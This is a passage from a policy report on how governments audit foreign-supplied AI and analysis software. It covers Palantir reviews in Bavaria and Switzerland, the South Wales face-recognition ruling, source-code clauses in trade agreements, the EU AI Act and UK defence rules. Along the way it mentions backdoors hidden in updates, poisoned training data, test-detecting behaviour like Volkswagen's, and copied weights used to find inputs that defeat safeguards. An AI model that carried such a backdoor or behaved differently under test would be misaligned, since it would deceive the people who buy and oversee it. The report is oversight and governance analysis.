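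Testing had begun in November 2022 on systems without real data. Tests with real data began in March 2023, after the code review, as the ministry told another member of parliament, Bergmüller (2023), in *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 05.12.2023*. According to Euro Security, the State Criminal Police Office evaluated the institute's report, and Herrmann announced that he would inform parliament of the result on 8 March 2023.

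Officials later described the result more strongly than the institute's own spokesman did. Herrmann said in 2025 that Fraunhofer had proved that IT security and data protection were comprehensively safeguarded. Michael Waidner of Fraunhofer SIT was more exact at a hearing of Baden-Württemberg's parliament in October 2025, recorded in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses des Inneren, für Digitalisierung und Kommunen* (2025). He described an isolated police data centre where updates arrive on storage media or through data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction, with no channel back for usage data or maintenance. He said his institute's analysis confirmed that secure operation "in this form" was possible and that no data could then leak. For the same reason, he dismissed fears about American authorities using US law to demand the data.

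Waidner's assurance about leaks depends heavily on the police installing the software in isolation from outside networks, so much of it would hold even if a later version of Gotham contained malicious code. Isolation protects less against sabotage, because an update that secretly left one person out of every search result would need no outside connection. Source code review is the safeguard against that kind of backdoor, but the full review covered one version.

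Waidner named a different remaining risk, that the system might become unavailable because of vulnerabilities or late updates. This makes it hard for the police to keep using the version that Fraunhofer examined, because known flaws in it would accumulate without fixes. Baden-Württemberg's ministry told Goll that the police would use special tools to check each update for backdoors and security holes. These checks offer some protection, but such tools are best at finding weaknesses that are already known.

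### Critics and secrecy

Professor Kothe, who represented the state's lawyers' association at the same hearing, did not dispute that someone had checked the original version, but objected that no software runs for five years without updates. A critic interviewed in heise online's *Police data analysis* made the same point and added that the only known review was a one-off with secret results. The critic also said that no state's data protection authority had tested the software in real operation.

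Denis Lehmkemper, Lower Saxony's data protection commissioner, told a committee in March 2026 that his office had not examined Palantir's system, and that he very much doubted it could or would be allowed to (Niedersächsischer Landtag, *Niederschrift über die 100*, 2026). When asked about updates that break earlier promises, he said the police would have to switch the system off, but he did not explain who would notice the broken promises. After the hearing, the state's Greens still called the software a "black box", while Palantir's representatives insisted that a data leak was technically impossible, according to heise online's *Lower Saxony*.

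Baden-Württemberg refused to show its Palantir contract to parliament, even under secrecy rules. The interior ministry told Binder that the documents would help criminals understand police methods and would reveal Palantir's trade secrets, and that redacting the sensitive parts would leave nothing meaningful. The contract also binds the state to confidentiality. Some of these reasons are fair, but parliament cannot see how often the state may inspect the code or whether Palantir can refuse.

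Baden-Württemberg signed on 20 March 2025, one day before the framework contract's prices for other states rose sharply. It planned to have the system running in the second quarter of 2026, more than three years after the Fraunhofer review.

### Whether VeRA contains machine learning

In May 2022 the Bavarian ministry said that VeRA itself offered no machine learning methods. Police analysts set its rules for merging records, and the system logs each merge so that others can retrace it. If this description is accurate, source code review suited the product.

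The best evidence on whether this still holds comes from Baden-Württemberg, which bought Gotham with a restricted version of Foundry, another Palantir product. Its ministry said in September 2025 that using AI was in principle impossible in this combination. The state cabinet had also expressly excluded Palantir's AI products. Bavaria does not appear to have publicly withdrawn its 2022 answer, but that answer described a particular set-up. Palantir launched its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects language models to customers' data, in April 2023, a few weeks after Bavaria's review ended. A customer could add such a product later, and a review of the 2022 code would reveal very little about it.

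Waidner told the hearing in Baden-Württemberg that police queries today mostly follow fixed rules and that machine learning will play a larger role. He called algorithmic bias a legitimate concern and responded that humans remain responsible for every decision. That is a rule about using the system and gives no information about its errors.

### The Swiss army's assessment

Swiss army staff assessed Palantir in 2024 and judged it much less favourably than the Bavarians had. Their internal report became widely known in December 2025, when the magazine Republik and the research collective WAV published an investigation into Palantir's attempts to win Swiss government customers. The staff worked from available information about the company and its products, and did not inspect source code or test an installed system.

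*UK Government Urged to Review Palantir Contracts After Swiss Security Report* (Abdullahi, 2025) describes the findings of a Swiss report on Palantir. The report noted that Palantir is an American company and that American authorities and intelligence services might be able to access sensitive data. It also warned of a loss of national sovereignty. The army might need Palantir's specialists permanently on site, which could limit its ability to act in a crisis. The report recommended looking for alternatives.

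Palantir said there was "no truth to it whatsoever" and that customers kept full control of their data. Swissinfo's *Why Palantir is becoming a risky bet for Switzerland* reports that Palantir executives told the reporters much the same in Zurich. The Swiss defence department later called the passage on American access a "precautionary risk assessment". In early 2026 Palantir took Republik to court in Zurich to make it publish a reply. Swiss law gives a right of reply to people and companies that object to how a periodical has presented facts about them. In such a case the court decides whether the magazine must print the other side's version, and it does not have to establish how secure the software is.

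The army staff had far less evidence about the code than Fraunhofer did, and they raised the possibility of access without establishing that it existed. Waidner's conditions largely address their worry about data, at least for a customer that keeps the system isolated, but not their worry about relying on the company's specialists. Baden-Württemberg's ministry, which was defending its purchase, told Binder that Palantir's products are so complex that the police could not run them without the company's support when needed. Reading the source code does not remove that dependence, which matters more for an army than for a police force because the company's engineers might have to travel to a war zone.

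### Face recognition in South Wales

The best-known court ruling on a foreign supplier's secrecy concerns the NEC software that South Wales Police used to scan crowds. The software compared faces from camera footage with a watchlist and alerted an officer if a match was close enough. The force scanned around 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, took the force to court, arguing that the cameras had captured his face twice. He lost in 2019 but won on several grounds in the Court of Appeal in August 2020.

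One ground was the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to consider how their actions affect people of different races and sexes. Bridges's expert witness, the computer scientist Anil Jain, said that neither he nor the police could judge whether the software was biased without access to the data NEC had trained it on. An NEC manager told the court that the company had used roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnic groups. He would not release the details, because they were commercially sensitive.

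The force offered its own figures, from an officer who had reviewed the alerts from past deployments and seen no sign of bias. But the force automatically deleted the faces that raised no alert. This protected the public's privacy, but it left no record of who had walked past, which the officer needed to compare error rates between groups. For example, if 9,500 white people and 500 black people passed a camera, and the software wrongly flagged 19 of the white people and 5 of the black people, an officer who looked only at the 24 false alerts would see that about four in five concerned white people. Yet the error rate would be five times as high for black people (1%) as for white people (0.2%).

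The judges found that the force had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent verification, that NEC's software was not biased, though they did not find that it was. They could understand why a manufacturer might keep its training data secret, but this did not excuse the police, who could not hand their legal duty over to a supplier. The court also held that the rules gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.

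The court did not order NEC to disclose anything. It put the burden on the buyer without saying how to meet it. South Wales Police did not appeal. It and London's Metropolitan Police commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the NEC software, and the laboratory published its results in 2023. The laboratory ran the software on faces of people whose identity, sex and ethnicity it knew, so it could measure errors for different groups without seeing the training data. This tests for unequal treatment more directly than inspecting the data, which can only suggest where errors are likely.

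A force in England can therefore meet its equality duty with a secret model if it tests the model thoroughly enough. On the court's reasoning, a force that can neither test the model nor get anyone else to do so should not use it. The ruling helps less with backdoors, because the duty concerns only equality.

### Huawei's cameras in Belgrade

Serbia's interior ministry agreed a partnership with Huawei in 2017. In 2019 the minister and the police director announced that Belgrade would get about 1,000 cameras with face recognition at 800 locations. The SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, asked for the documents and got almost nothing, because the ministry treated them as confidential. Some of the early details came from Huawei, which had described its Belgrade trials on its website. The page disappeared after SHARE wrote about it. Volunteers then mapped the cameras in the streets.

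Serbian law requires an assessment of such a system's effects on privacy before it starts operating. The state commissioner for data protection found that the ministry's 2019 assessment did not meet the legal requirements, and he found fault with a second version in 2020. In 2021 the government withdrew a draft police law that would have allowed mass face recognition, and in 2022 it withdrew another. The police have said they do not use the face recognition function.

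The commissioner had influence although he examined paperwork, not the software. He could ask whether the police had a lawful reason for the cameras, what the risks were and why less intrusive means would not do. A flawed answer can stop a project without a code review. But his work could not establish whether the cameras send data elsewhere, how accurate they are for Serbian faces, or whether someone has switched on the face recognition, for which the public has only the word of the police.

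Serbia had a weaker position with Huawei than Britain did. It had no centre like Banbury and no published right to the company's source code. Because the agreement is confidential, it is impossible to say whether officials ever asked for one.

### The German intelligence and army decisions

In May 2026 German media reported that the domestic intelligence agency, the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution, had chosen software from the French company ChapsVision over Palantir's. DW's *German intelligence offices snub US-owned Palantir software* (2026) reports that neither the agency nor ChapsVision confirmed this. An interior ministry spokesperson said that such choices depend on the available technology, not the manufacturer. The agency's president, Sinan Selen, had earlier urged European security services to be careful with American software.

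It is not public whether the agency examined the source code of either product. A French supplier reduces the risk from American law and politics, but German officials would still need a way to inspect the software. Franziska Görlitz, a lawyer at the German Society for Civil Rights, welcomed the reported decision but said that other producers' analysis tools are "black boxes" too. Her organisation has challenged police laws that allow such software, including Bavaria's, before the Federal Constitutional Court. One of its complaints, according to heise online's *Constitutional complaint against Palantir deployment in Bavaria*, is a lack of safeguards against software errors.

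The German armed forces gave a clearer reason for their own refusal. Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads their cyber branch, confirmed in April 2026 that they would not use Palantir for a planned cloud and AI project. Großwald's *Bundeswehr Will Not Use Palantir for Military Cloud and AI Project* reports that he called it "unthinkable" at present for a company's staff to have access to national data. Bavaria had faced the same issue and settled it by vetting and escorting the staff. The two buyers accepted different levels of risk, and inspecting the software would not have resolved that difference.

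Federal police forces had not decided either way. The interior ministry told parliament that it would combine separate modules instead of buying one complete product, according to heise online's *Phantom Palantir*. Smaller modules are easier to review and replace one at a time, but somebody also has to check the connections between them.

### What each reviewer could see

| Reviewer | Product | Open to the reviewer | Missing |
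|---|---|---|---|
| Fraunhofer SIT for the Bavarian police, 2022–23 | Palantir Gotham | Full source code of one version, a development environment, penetration tests | Full reviews of later versions; any public proof that the code matches the installed program |
| Swiss army staff, 2024 | Palantir's software | Available information about the company and products | Source code and an installed system |
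| South Wales Police, up to 2020 | NEC face recognition | Alerts from its own deployments | Training data, and the faces that raised no alert |
| Serbia's data protection commissioner, 2019–20 | Huawei cameras | The ministry's written assessments | The software and the cameras in operation |
| German domestic intelligence agency, 2026 | Palantir and ChapsVision | Not public | Not public |

The reviews with more access to the product were not more open to the public. Fraunhofer had the most access, but its report is secret. Outsiders could read and debate the Serbian commissioner's objections, although he had seen the least of the technology. The South Wales case produced the most useful public record because a court made both the police and the supplier's witness explain themselves.

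The reviewers also asked different questions, so Bavaria and the Swiss army could disagree about Palantir without either being careless. Fraunhofer looked for security flaws and hidden functions in a program, while the Swiss staff considered what might happen if relations with the supplier or its government went wrong. The Swiss concerns would have been much the same even if Palantir's code had no flaws.

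Only the NEC software was certainly a trained model, and there is no record of anyone outside the company examining its weights. Fraunhofer's methods would have helped only a little if it had been asked to examine them. A penetration test could show whether an outsider can replace the weights file, but not what the model had learned. Bavaria's contract runs until April 2027, and the state can extend it up to four times, by one year each time. If the state also wants Palantir's AI products, the reviewers will need different tools.

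## What trade-secret law, trade agreements and contracts allow

The Fraunhofer institute could read Gotham's source code because Bavaria's contract gave the police a right to a review. Without such a term, a government that buys a foreign model can rarely make the supplier open it to inspection. Trade-secret law lets the supplier keep the details secret, and many governments have agreed in trade deals not to force software companies to show their code.

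### Trade secrets

Most countries define a trade secret as the World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property does. Information qualifies if people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot easily get it, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of a proprietary model easily meet this definition, and its training data usually does too.

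Unlike a patent, which lasts about 20 years and requires the inventor to publish the invention, a trade secret needs no registration and can last indefinitely. It ends once the information is public. Nobody can claim the weights of DeepSeek's R1 as a trade secret, because the company published them, but it can still keep its training data secret.

Trade-secret law protects a company against people who improperly take, use or pass on its secrets. It does not oblige the company to explain its product to customers. A buyer in the EU may study, test and take apart a product it lawfully holds unless it has agreed not to, and software suppliers usually require that agreement. The buyer rarely owns the software and instead buys a licence to use a copy on stated terms. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the buyer does not have a copy.

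Copyright law gives a buyer slightly more room. The Belgian government's recruitment office, Selor, decompiled part of a faulty program supplied by Top System, translating the binary back into readable code, and switched off the function that caused the trouble. Top System sued, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a lawful buyer may decompile a program to correct errors and that a contract cannot rule this out completely. The ruling does little for the buyer of a trained model, because a detector that mistakes tractors for tanks has no faulty line of code to find and switch off.

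Suppliers have reason to worry about showing secrets to a state body, because a leak cannot be undone and officials, outside contractors and the contractors' next employers may all see the material. The state may also be funding a competitor. Poland's army has tried to build its own battlefield system, and India's government is paying for Indian language models, so a foreign supplier might suspect that an inspector's notes would reach a local rival.

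Suppliers take a greater risk by showing auditors a model's weights than by showing source code. A reviewer who remembers a piece of Gotham's code has learned a technique, but someone who copies a 140-gigabyte file of weights has the working model and can run it without paying. That person can also experiment on the weights to find inputs that defeat the model's safeguards, then use those inputs against the supplier's other customers.

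In 1984 the US Supreme Court ruled on a complaint by the chemicals company Monsanto, which had given the Environmental Protection Agency secret test data about its pesticides. The court held that trade secrets are property, and that the government owes compensation if it promises to keep them confidential and then discloses them. An American company that shows its model weights to a foreign ministry has to rely on that country's courts instead.

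Trade-secret law does not stop a state from passing a law that requires disclosure. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets expressly leaves such laws in place. India has used this power to make sellers of surveillance cameras submit their source code for testing.

### What trade agreements forbid

Some trade agreements limit laws like India's. The best-known clause is Article 19.16 of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement, in force since 2020. The official text, in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), bars the three governments from demanding the source code of software from another member country, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. A regulator or court may still demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, provided it has safeguards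 against leaks. Under a footnote, such disclosure does not affect the code's status as a trade secret.

The equivalent clause in the trans-Pacific agreement, whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and Britain, is narrower. The Open Rights Group's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* shows that it covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. It would not cover custom analysis software for a police force, but it might cover a chatbot sold to the general public.

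| | US-Mexico-Canada, Article 19.16 | Trans-Pacific, Article 14.17 | EU-Japan, Article 8.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Any | Mass-market only, and not for critical infrastructure | Any |
| Algorithms | Covered if expressed in the source code | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Government purchases | The digital chapter does not apply | The electronic commerce chapter does not apply | Suppliers may give access voluntarily, for instance in a purchase |
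| Access for authorities | For a specific investigation, inspection or case | Governments may require changes to code that breaks their laws | For competition cases and the enforcement of intellectual property |
| National security | General exception | General exception | General exception, plus one for defence purchases |

For a ministry buying a system, the row on government purchases matters most. The North American and trans-Pacific bans on demanding source code apply when governments make laws, but not when they buy products. Canada's army could therefore refuse to consider any American supplier that will not show its source code. If someone objected, Canada could also use the security exception, which lets each government take the measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests.

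The EU-Japan wording is less clear, because it refers to suppliers giving access voluntarily. A company that accepts a tender condition presumably does so voluntarily, since it could have declined to bid. But *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024), a brief from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government on what source-code clauses mean for Britain, lists access to source code in public purchasing as one of the difficulties they create. One of its two proposed ways forward is to remove the clauses and adjust the treaty rules on trade secrets. *Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA*, written by the Jakarta research institute ERIA for the negotiators of a Southeast Asian digital agreement, recommends stating explicitly that the ban does not apply to public purchasing or commercial contracts.

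The bans restrict public bodies more when they are not the buyer. If Canadian police buy face recognition from an American company, they can negotiate whatever access they like. A privacy regulator can demand the source code while investigating that product. But a Canadian law requiring every seller of face recognition to deposit its source code with a government laboratory would probably break the agreement, unless Canada could justify it on security grounds.

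Public Citizen, an American consumer group, objects in its *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025) that a regulator may need to see the code before it has grounds for an investigation. This is a fair criticism, but the clause also allows inspections and examinations, so a regulator may not have to wait until someone has been harmed. The group's other objection, that the clause limits independent audits, seems stronger, because only a regulator or a court may demand the code and a university team would have to work through one of them.

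EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, raised similar concerns about the EU-Japan clause and pointed to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognise official tests and pollute less during them. Outside testing failed to detect this for years, but reading the software would have exposed it. Irion (2022) argues more generally in *Algorithms Off-limits?* that accountability will suffer if trade law restricts access to source code.

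Officials have acted on these clauses. In April 2021, the European Commission's trade department asked for narrower wording on source code in the draft AI law, to fit the EU's agreement with Britain. According to the newsletter Most Favoured Nation's *Digital Trade Rulez*, which draws on reporting by Euractiv, the department wanted to remove the promise of "full" access for authorities, and the published draft contained the changes it requested.

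More clauses of this kind are coming. In *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, Kushe (2026) reports that the agreement bars India from demanding source code as a condition for import, sale or use. India's camera tests appear to make such a demand, so India would probably have to defend them on security grounds when they apply to European makers. Kushe sees an imbalance, because the EU's AI law gives European authorities access to the systems they supervise. That advantage is less secure if the ban also binds the EU, because domestic law does not excuse a party from its treaty obligations.

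The United States stopped supporting a worldwide ban in 2023, and the agreement on electronic commerce that 67 WTO members signed in March 2026 does not contain one. In July 2026 the US government declined to extend the North American agreement in its current form. The agreement remains in force and will be reviewed every year, according to *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026) by ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours open digital trade. ITIF wants the exclusion for government purchasing to apply only where a government can show that a rule is necessary to protect sensitive information and the other two members do not object. ITIF was mainly concerned with rules about where data must be stored, but if the members narrowed the exclusion that far, an army's demand for source code might lose its protection as well.

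Most of the purchases in the previous sections are not covered by such a clause. The EU has no trade agreement with the United States that contains one, so Poland and Germany are free to demand American code. South Wales Police's purchase from NEC is the exception, because Britain has such an agreement with Japan. The UK government promoted that agreement as going further than the EU's because it also prevents the forced transfer of algorithms. South Wales Police could still have negotiated for access when it bought the software.

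### Whether weights count as source code

The North American agreement does not define source code, which ordinarily means text that programmers write. Programmers do not write a model's weights. The agreement defines an algorithm as a "defined sequence of steps" for solving a problem or getting a result, and a draft agreement between Singapore and South Korea used the same definition (Singapore Ministry of Trade and Industry, 2022). But the North American clause protects an algorithm only if the source code expresses it, as does the British-Japanese clause (Open Rights Group, *UK-Japan Comprehensive Economic Partnership Agreement*).

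The three-weight model from the first section makes the difficulty concrete. Suppose a programmer types this line:

score = 0.5 × length + 0.1 × speed − 5

The numbers are part of the source code, so the ban covers them. Now suppose the programmer types

score = a × length + b × speed + c

and the program loads a, b and c from a separate file, which training has produced. The source code expresses the steps of multiplying and adding, but the three numbers are data that the steps use. On a literal reading the ban covers the line and not the file, although the two programs behave identically. Every large model works in the second way.

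A supplier could reply that the algorithm includes the weights, because its steps do not produce the promised result without them. It could also argue that the negotiators wanted to protect the valuable part of a program, which in an AI model is the weights. The literal reading, which excludes weights, seems stronger because the negotiators chose to protect only algorithms expressed in source code. Training data is even further from the meaning of "source code" or "algorithm".

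No published ruling has settled whether trade-agreement clauses on source code also cover model weights. TACD, an alliance of European and American consumer groups, warns that manufacturers may invoke these clauses even against laws that mainly concern binaries, and a company asked for weights could do the same. The *USMCA Joint Review Tracker*, kept by the trade association ICPA, lists a side letter on source code and model weights among the possible results of the current review. The three governments would have little need for such a letter if they thought the existing text clearly covered weights.

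### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act came into force in 2024 and applies in stages. It does not cover AI systems that a supplier sells, or a buyer uses, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore does not cover Poland's Saturn or the tools of Germany's domestic intelligence agency. If police forces also use one of these products, the Act applies to that use.

The Act classifies many police uses of AI as high-risk, including remote face recognition, profiling suspects, and judging whether someone is likely to offend again. Suppliers of these systems must keep technical documentation, test for accuracy and bias, and give the police usable instructions. The Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people. If the Bavarian ministry's description of VeRA in 2022 was right, that version may not count as AI under the Act.

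Each EU member state must name an authority to supervise high-risk police AI systems, normally its data protection authority or a body with the same independence. Under Article 74 of the EU AI Act, the supplier must give this authority full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data. The authority can get the source code only if it needs the code to judge whether the system complies, and if tests and audits based on the documents and data have failed to settle the matter.

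An outside body must assess some face recognition systems before they go on sale, and for police systems that body is the supervising authority. As a last resort, the assessing body may examine the trained model, "including its relevant parameters", which means the weights. Makers of most other police systems assess their own products.

In the South Wales case, NEC refused to give a court the details of its training data. Had the case happened in the EU after these rules applied, NEC could not have refused to give them to the supervising authority. The authority must keep what it learns confidential, so the police would still see only the result.

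The Act also covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Their makers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the content used for training. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and it may require access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. It can restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access for an evaluation.

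A defence ministry may benefit indirectly if it uses a language model that the public can also buy, because the Commission may already have examined that model. But the Act does not entitle the ministry to see the findings, and the Commission will not have tested the model for military work.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, including most live face recognition by police in public places |
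| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for general-purpose models sold before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for police systems and most other listed high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for high-risk systems that public authorities already had |

The EU AI Act's rules for police systems were due to apply in August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready. A police force that installs a system before then and does not change it much may have until 2030 to comply, so for now the supervising authorities can enforce few of the Act's requirements against it.

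### What British defence buyers have to ask for

Armed forces that the Act does not cover have to set their own rules and get suppliers to agree to them. The UK Ministry of Defence published its rules in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. The directive is addressed to the ministry's staff and uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones. Paragraphs 198 to 204 deal with suppliers.

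Paragraph 198 requires the ministry to have as much confidence in AI from outside as in AI it builds or orders for itself. Where a supplier's evidence falls short, the ministry's team may have to set up its own means of checking. Suppliers who deliver directly must understand defence security, policies and standards (199), and teams must require them to show they are competent for the job (200). For a model that affects safety, competence means having suitable people, processes and experience, and evidence to support the safety case.

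Paragraph 201 recognises that most developers build on commercial or open-source tools, libraries and data, which the ministry cannot check as thoroughly as custom software. The supplier must therefore argue convincingly that these parts do not undermine confidence in the result. Paragraph 202 requires the origin of all training and test data, including third-party data, to be documented and assured, partly to ensure that nobody has planted a vulnerability in it.

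Paragraph 202 is the most demanding and the most directly relevant to backdoors. A company that trains a tank detector on 200,000 labelled photographs could comply by recording where each batch came from, but the maker of a large language model trained on a substantial part of the public internet could not do this in any detail. Taken literally, the paragraph would rule out most leading language models.

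The directive's paragraph on access, 203, is much weaker. Contracts "should consider" access to data, algorithms and the resulting models throughout the system's life, so a team that considered access and decided not to ask for it would have complied. Contracts should also make clear who owns the data, algorithms and models. Under paragraph 204, staff who assess foreign export controls should look at data and models as well as algorithms, so that Britain stays free to maintain, modify, upgrade and operate what it has bought.

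Two other paragraphs partly make up for this. Before anyone reuses an existing model, the person responsible for the risk must be satisfied that they have enough information to understand it (paragraph 166). If the uncertainty left after checking is too great for the intended use, the ministry must not adopt the AI (paragraph 206). An official could use either paragraph to turn down a supplier who disclosed too little. However, the ministry's cover note describes the directive as in many ways an ideal end state, because many of the supporting tools did not exist yet.

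### Clauses for weights and data

A directive binds officials but not suppliers, so the ministry has to turn it into contract terms. Di Cooke's brief for the Washington think tank CSIS, *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), finds that it has not yet done so. The ministry's standard contract conditions were built around patents, designs and technical documents, and do not cover training data, model weights, evaluation datasets or configuration files. A British team could sign the usual contract, with the usual rights over software and technical data, and still have no clear claim to the parts that make the model work.

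Faster procurement also leaves less time to inspect a product before signing. In April 2026 the ministry opened a three-month route for buying software and AI. Contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken six and a half years on average to award. Fraunhofer's review of a single version of Gotham took up to eight months, so a similar review would not fit into the new route. The buyer would have to inspect after signing, which it can do only if the contract gives it the right.

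CSIS proposes new standard clauses that would set out the ministry's rights over each kind of material, according to what the mission needs. For larger contracts, it also proposes escrow and step-in rights. Under escrow, a neutral third party holds the weights, training data and configuration files and hands them to the ministry if the supplier fails or refuses access. A step-in right generally lets a customer take over a failing service or bring in someone else to run it. These suppliers would also have to give notice before withdrawing or materially changing a service, name a successor in advance, and provide tools for moving the model to another system.

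Escrow only works if someone maintains it. Suppose a supplier deposits version 1 in January and the army is using version 4 by December. If the supplier then goes bankrupt, the army recovers a model it no longer uses. The escrow agent should receive every version, check that the deposited file is identical to the one in use, and run it from time to time to check that nothing is missing. The army also needs suitable computers and people who can run the model.

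Escrow of this kind protects the buyer against losing the system, but by itself it does not let anyone inspect the model while the supplier is in business. For that the buyer needs an audit right, although the same deposit could serve both purposes. Auditors could examine the weights on the escrow agent's premises and leave with their findings but no copy, which would partly address the supplier's fear of leaks.

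CSIS also wants suppliers above a certain threshold to disclose what their products depend on, both at signing and after any important change. They would list the large models built into the product, other companies' components, and the countries where the computing takes place. This disclosure could matter more than any right against the main contractor. For example, a British firm selling a planning tool that runs on an American language model may not have the model's weights, so it could not give the army access to them.

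The brief describes JSP 936 as giving the ministry a right of access to weights, training data and evaluation code that depends on the supplier's cooperation. Paragraph 203 does not go that far, and the clauses CSIS proposes would have to create a new right. It is uncertain whether suppliers would sign them. A small firm that needs its first defence contract may agree to deposit its weights, though CSIS warns that demands over intellectual property can hurt such firms. A leading American laboratory, with few rivals and many other customers, has much less reason to agree.

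### Why suppliers withhold information

*Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) gives the fullest account of suppliers' reluctance in this field, though it predates most of these rules. Powell and Oswald interviewed 28 people from government, industry and academia between June and September 2023 and held a workshop with 11 industry representatives. Both worked for a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

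Suppliers reportedly often withhold information because of trade secrecy and commercial intellectual property. Copyright was another obstacle, because disclosing training data may reveal that a company used other people's work without permission. One government interviewee called the origin of data the "biggest issue" with AI from outside suppliers. Companies also complained that nobody told them exactly what evidence the government wanted. In long supply chains, the main contractor may not have the information.

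The study is indirect evidence of suppliers' motives. For both the trade-secrecy and the copyright explanation, Powell and Oswald cite interviews with government representatives, who were describing what companies had told them or what they themselves suspected. A company might also keep quiet because its testing was thin, and it would be unlikely to tell a customer that.

A police lawyer summed up the interviewees' preferred remedy as "contract is king". Powell and Oswald suggested clauses that allow audits and spot checks, including by independent third parties, and that require evidence of where data came from and a saved copy of the system's state when it causes harm. Buyers might also want to know who the supplier's other customers are, and to limit how far the supplier can use their data to improve its product. A supplier that would not disclose something could instead give a warranty,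 a binding promise that a certain fact is true. The researchers doubted that this would be enough for national security. A warranty that a model contains no backdoor entitles the buyer to damages if it proves false, but does not help anyone find the backdoor.

Some of this has changed since 2023. Companies can now consult JSP 936 to see what British defence wants. In the EU, makers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, and the Commission can demand more information. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle copyright claims by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, which gives other companies a stronger reason to keep their training data private. Buyers also have better open-weight models to turn to, so a supplier that refuses access to its weights has to offer something better than the models they can download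 for free. But the standard clauses that Powell and Oswald wanted for Britain were still missing from defence contracts when CSIS examined the question in 2026.

### Judging the supplier

A government that cannot inspect a product can examine the company that makes it, and Australia has a procedure for doing so. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence Risk Assessment Guidance* asks whether a foreign government could direct a supplier to act against its customers, through ownership, the laws of its home country, or less visible pressure. The department reasons that ordinary cyber security standards may not fully protect a buyer from a compromised supplier. A supplier could receive such an order after its product has passed every test.

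The assessment has two stages. The first is a questionnaire that takes 60 to 90 minutes to complete using public sources. The buyer first checks whether the supplier's beneficial owner, the person or body that ultimately owns it, comes from a Five Eyes country: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain or the United States. If so, the buyer skips the remaining questions about foreign ownership and moves on to general cyber security checks. If not, the buyer asks whether the home government could compel the company to hand over data, whether Australia has publicly blamed that country for cyber attacks, and whether sanctions apply. Bad answers lead to the second stage, a full assessment of the threat, the buyer's exposure and possible remedies.

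The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence (FOCI) Risk Assessment Guidance* describes its procedure as voluntary for organisations in general. It became compulsory in July 2025 for federal agencies buying technology that handles official or classified information (Pollock, 2025, *Compliance with foreign ownership guidance now mandatory for fed gov tech procurement*).

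Agencies can also use the optional contract terms in the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence (FOCI) Model Clause Bank* (2026). Bidders fill out a form on where they pay tax, who owns them, whether anyone has ever compelled them to reveal information about their services, and which foreign laws could force them to give others access to the agency's information or systems. Further clauses cover changes of ownership, remote access and the removal of staff. The department refers buyers to a separate set of cyber clauses for audit rights and the use of AI, so an agency that used only the ownership terms might have no right to examine the supplier's model.

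This approach costs little and needs only honest answers from the supplier. It also suits the questions that code review handles worst, such as what the next update may contain. But it does not measure a model's accuracy or fairness, and it depends on knowing who owns the supplier. Crypto AG would have passed as a private company in a neutral democracy. Even knowing the real owner would not have raised a concern for an Australian buyer using this form, because from the early 1990s the sole owner was the CIA, an agency of a fellow Five Eyes country.

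The first question on the form is the weak point, because most of the leading AI companies are American. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, and the Australian Institute of Company Directors advised company boards to consider the foreign ownership, control or influence of their AI suppliers. The guidance did not exempt American suppliers. iTnews' *Foreign control of AI vendors a board-level risk, ASD says* noted that the two bodies gave no particular reason for the advice, but that it followed a US government order in June restricting access to Anthropic's most powerful models. An Australian agency buying from Anthropic would probably still answer yes to the first question and go no further.

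## Export controls and the supplier's home government

The American order of June 2026 that preceded the Australian guidance was an export control. Export controls are laws that require a government licence before goods, software or technical knowledge go to foreigners. They can stop an inspection the supplier has agreed to, because the supplier's contract with a foreign ministry does not bind its own government.

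### How an export licence works

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian products that also have military uses. Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, the recipient and the intended use. The same item may need a licence for China but not for Germany. BIS also lists foreign companies that it considers a threat, and it can change its rules without consulting the public first. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which concerns companies linked to listed firms, took effect the day it was published.

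American law controls four kinds of movement:

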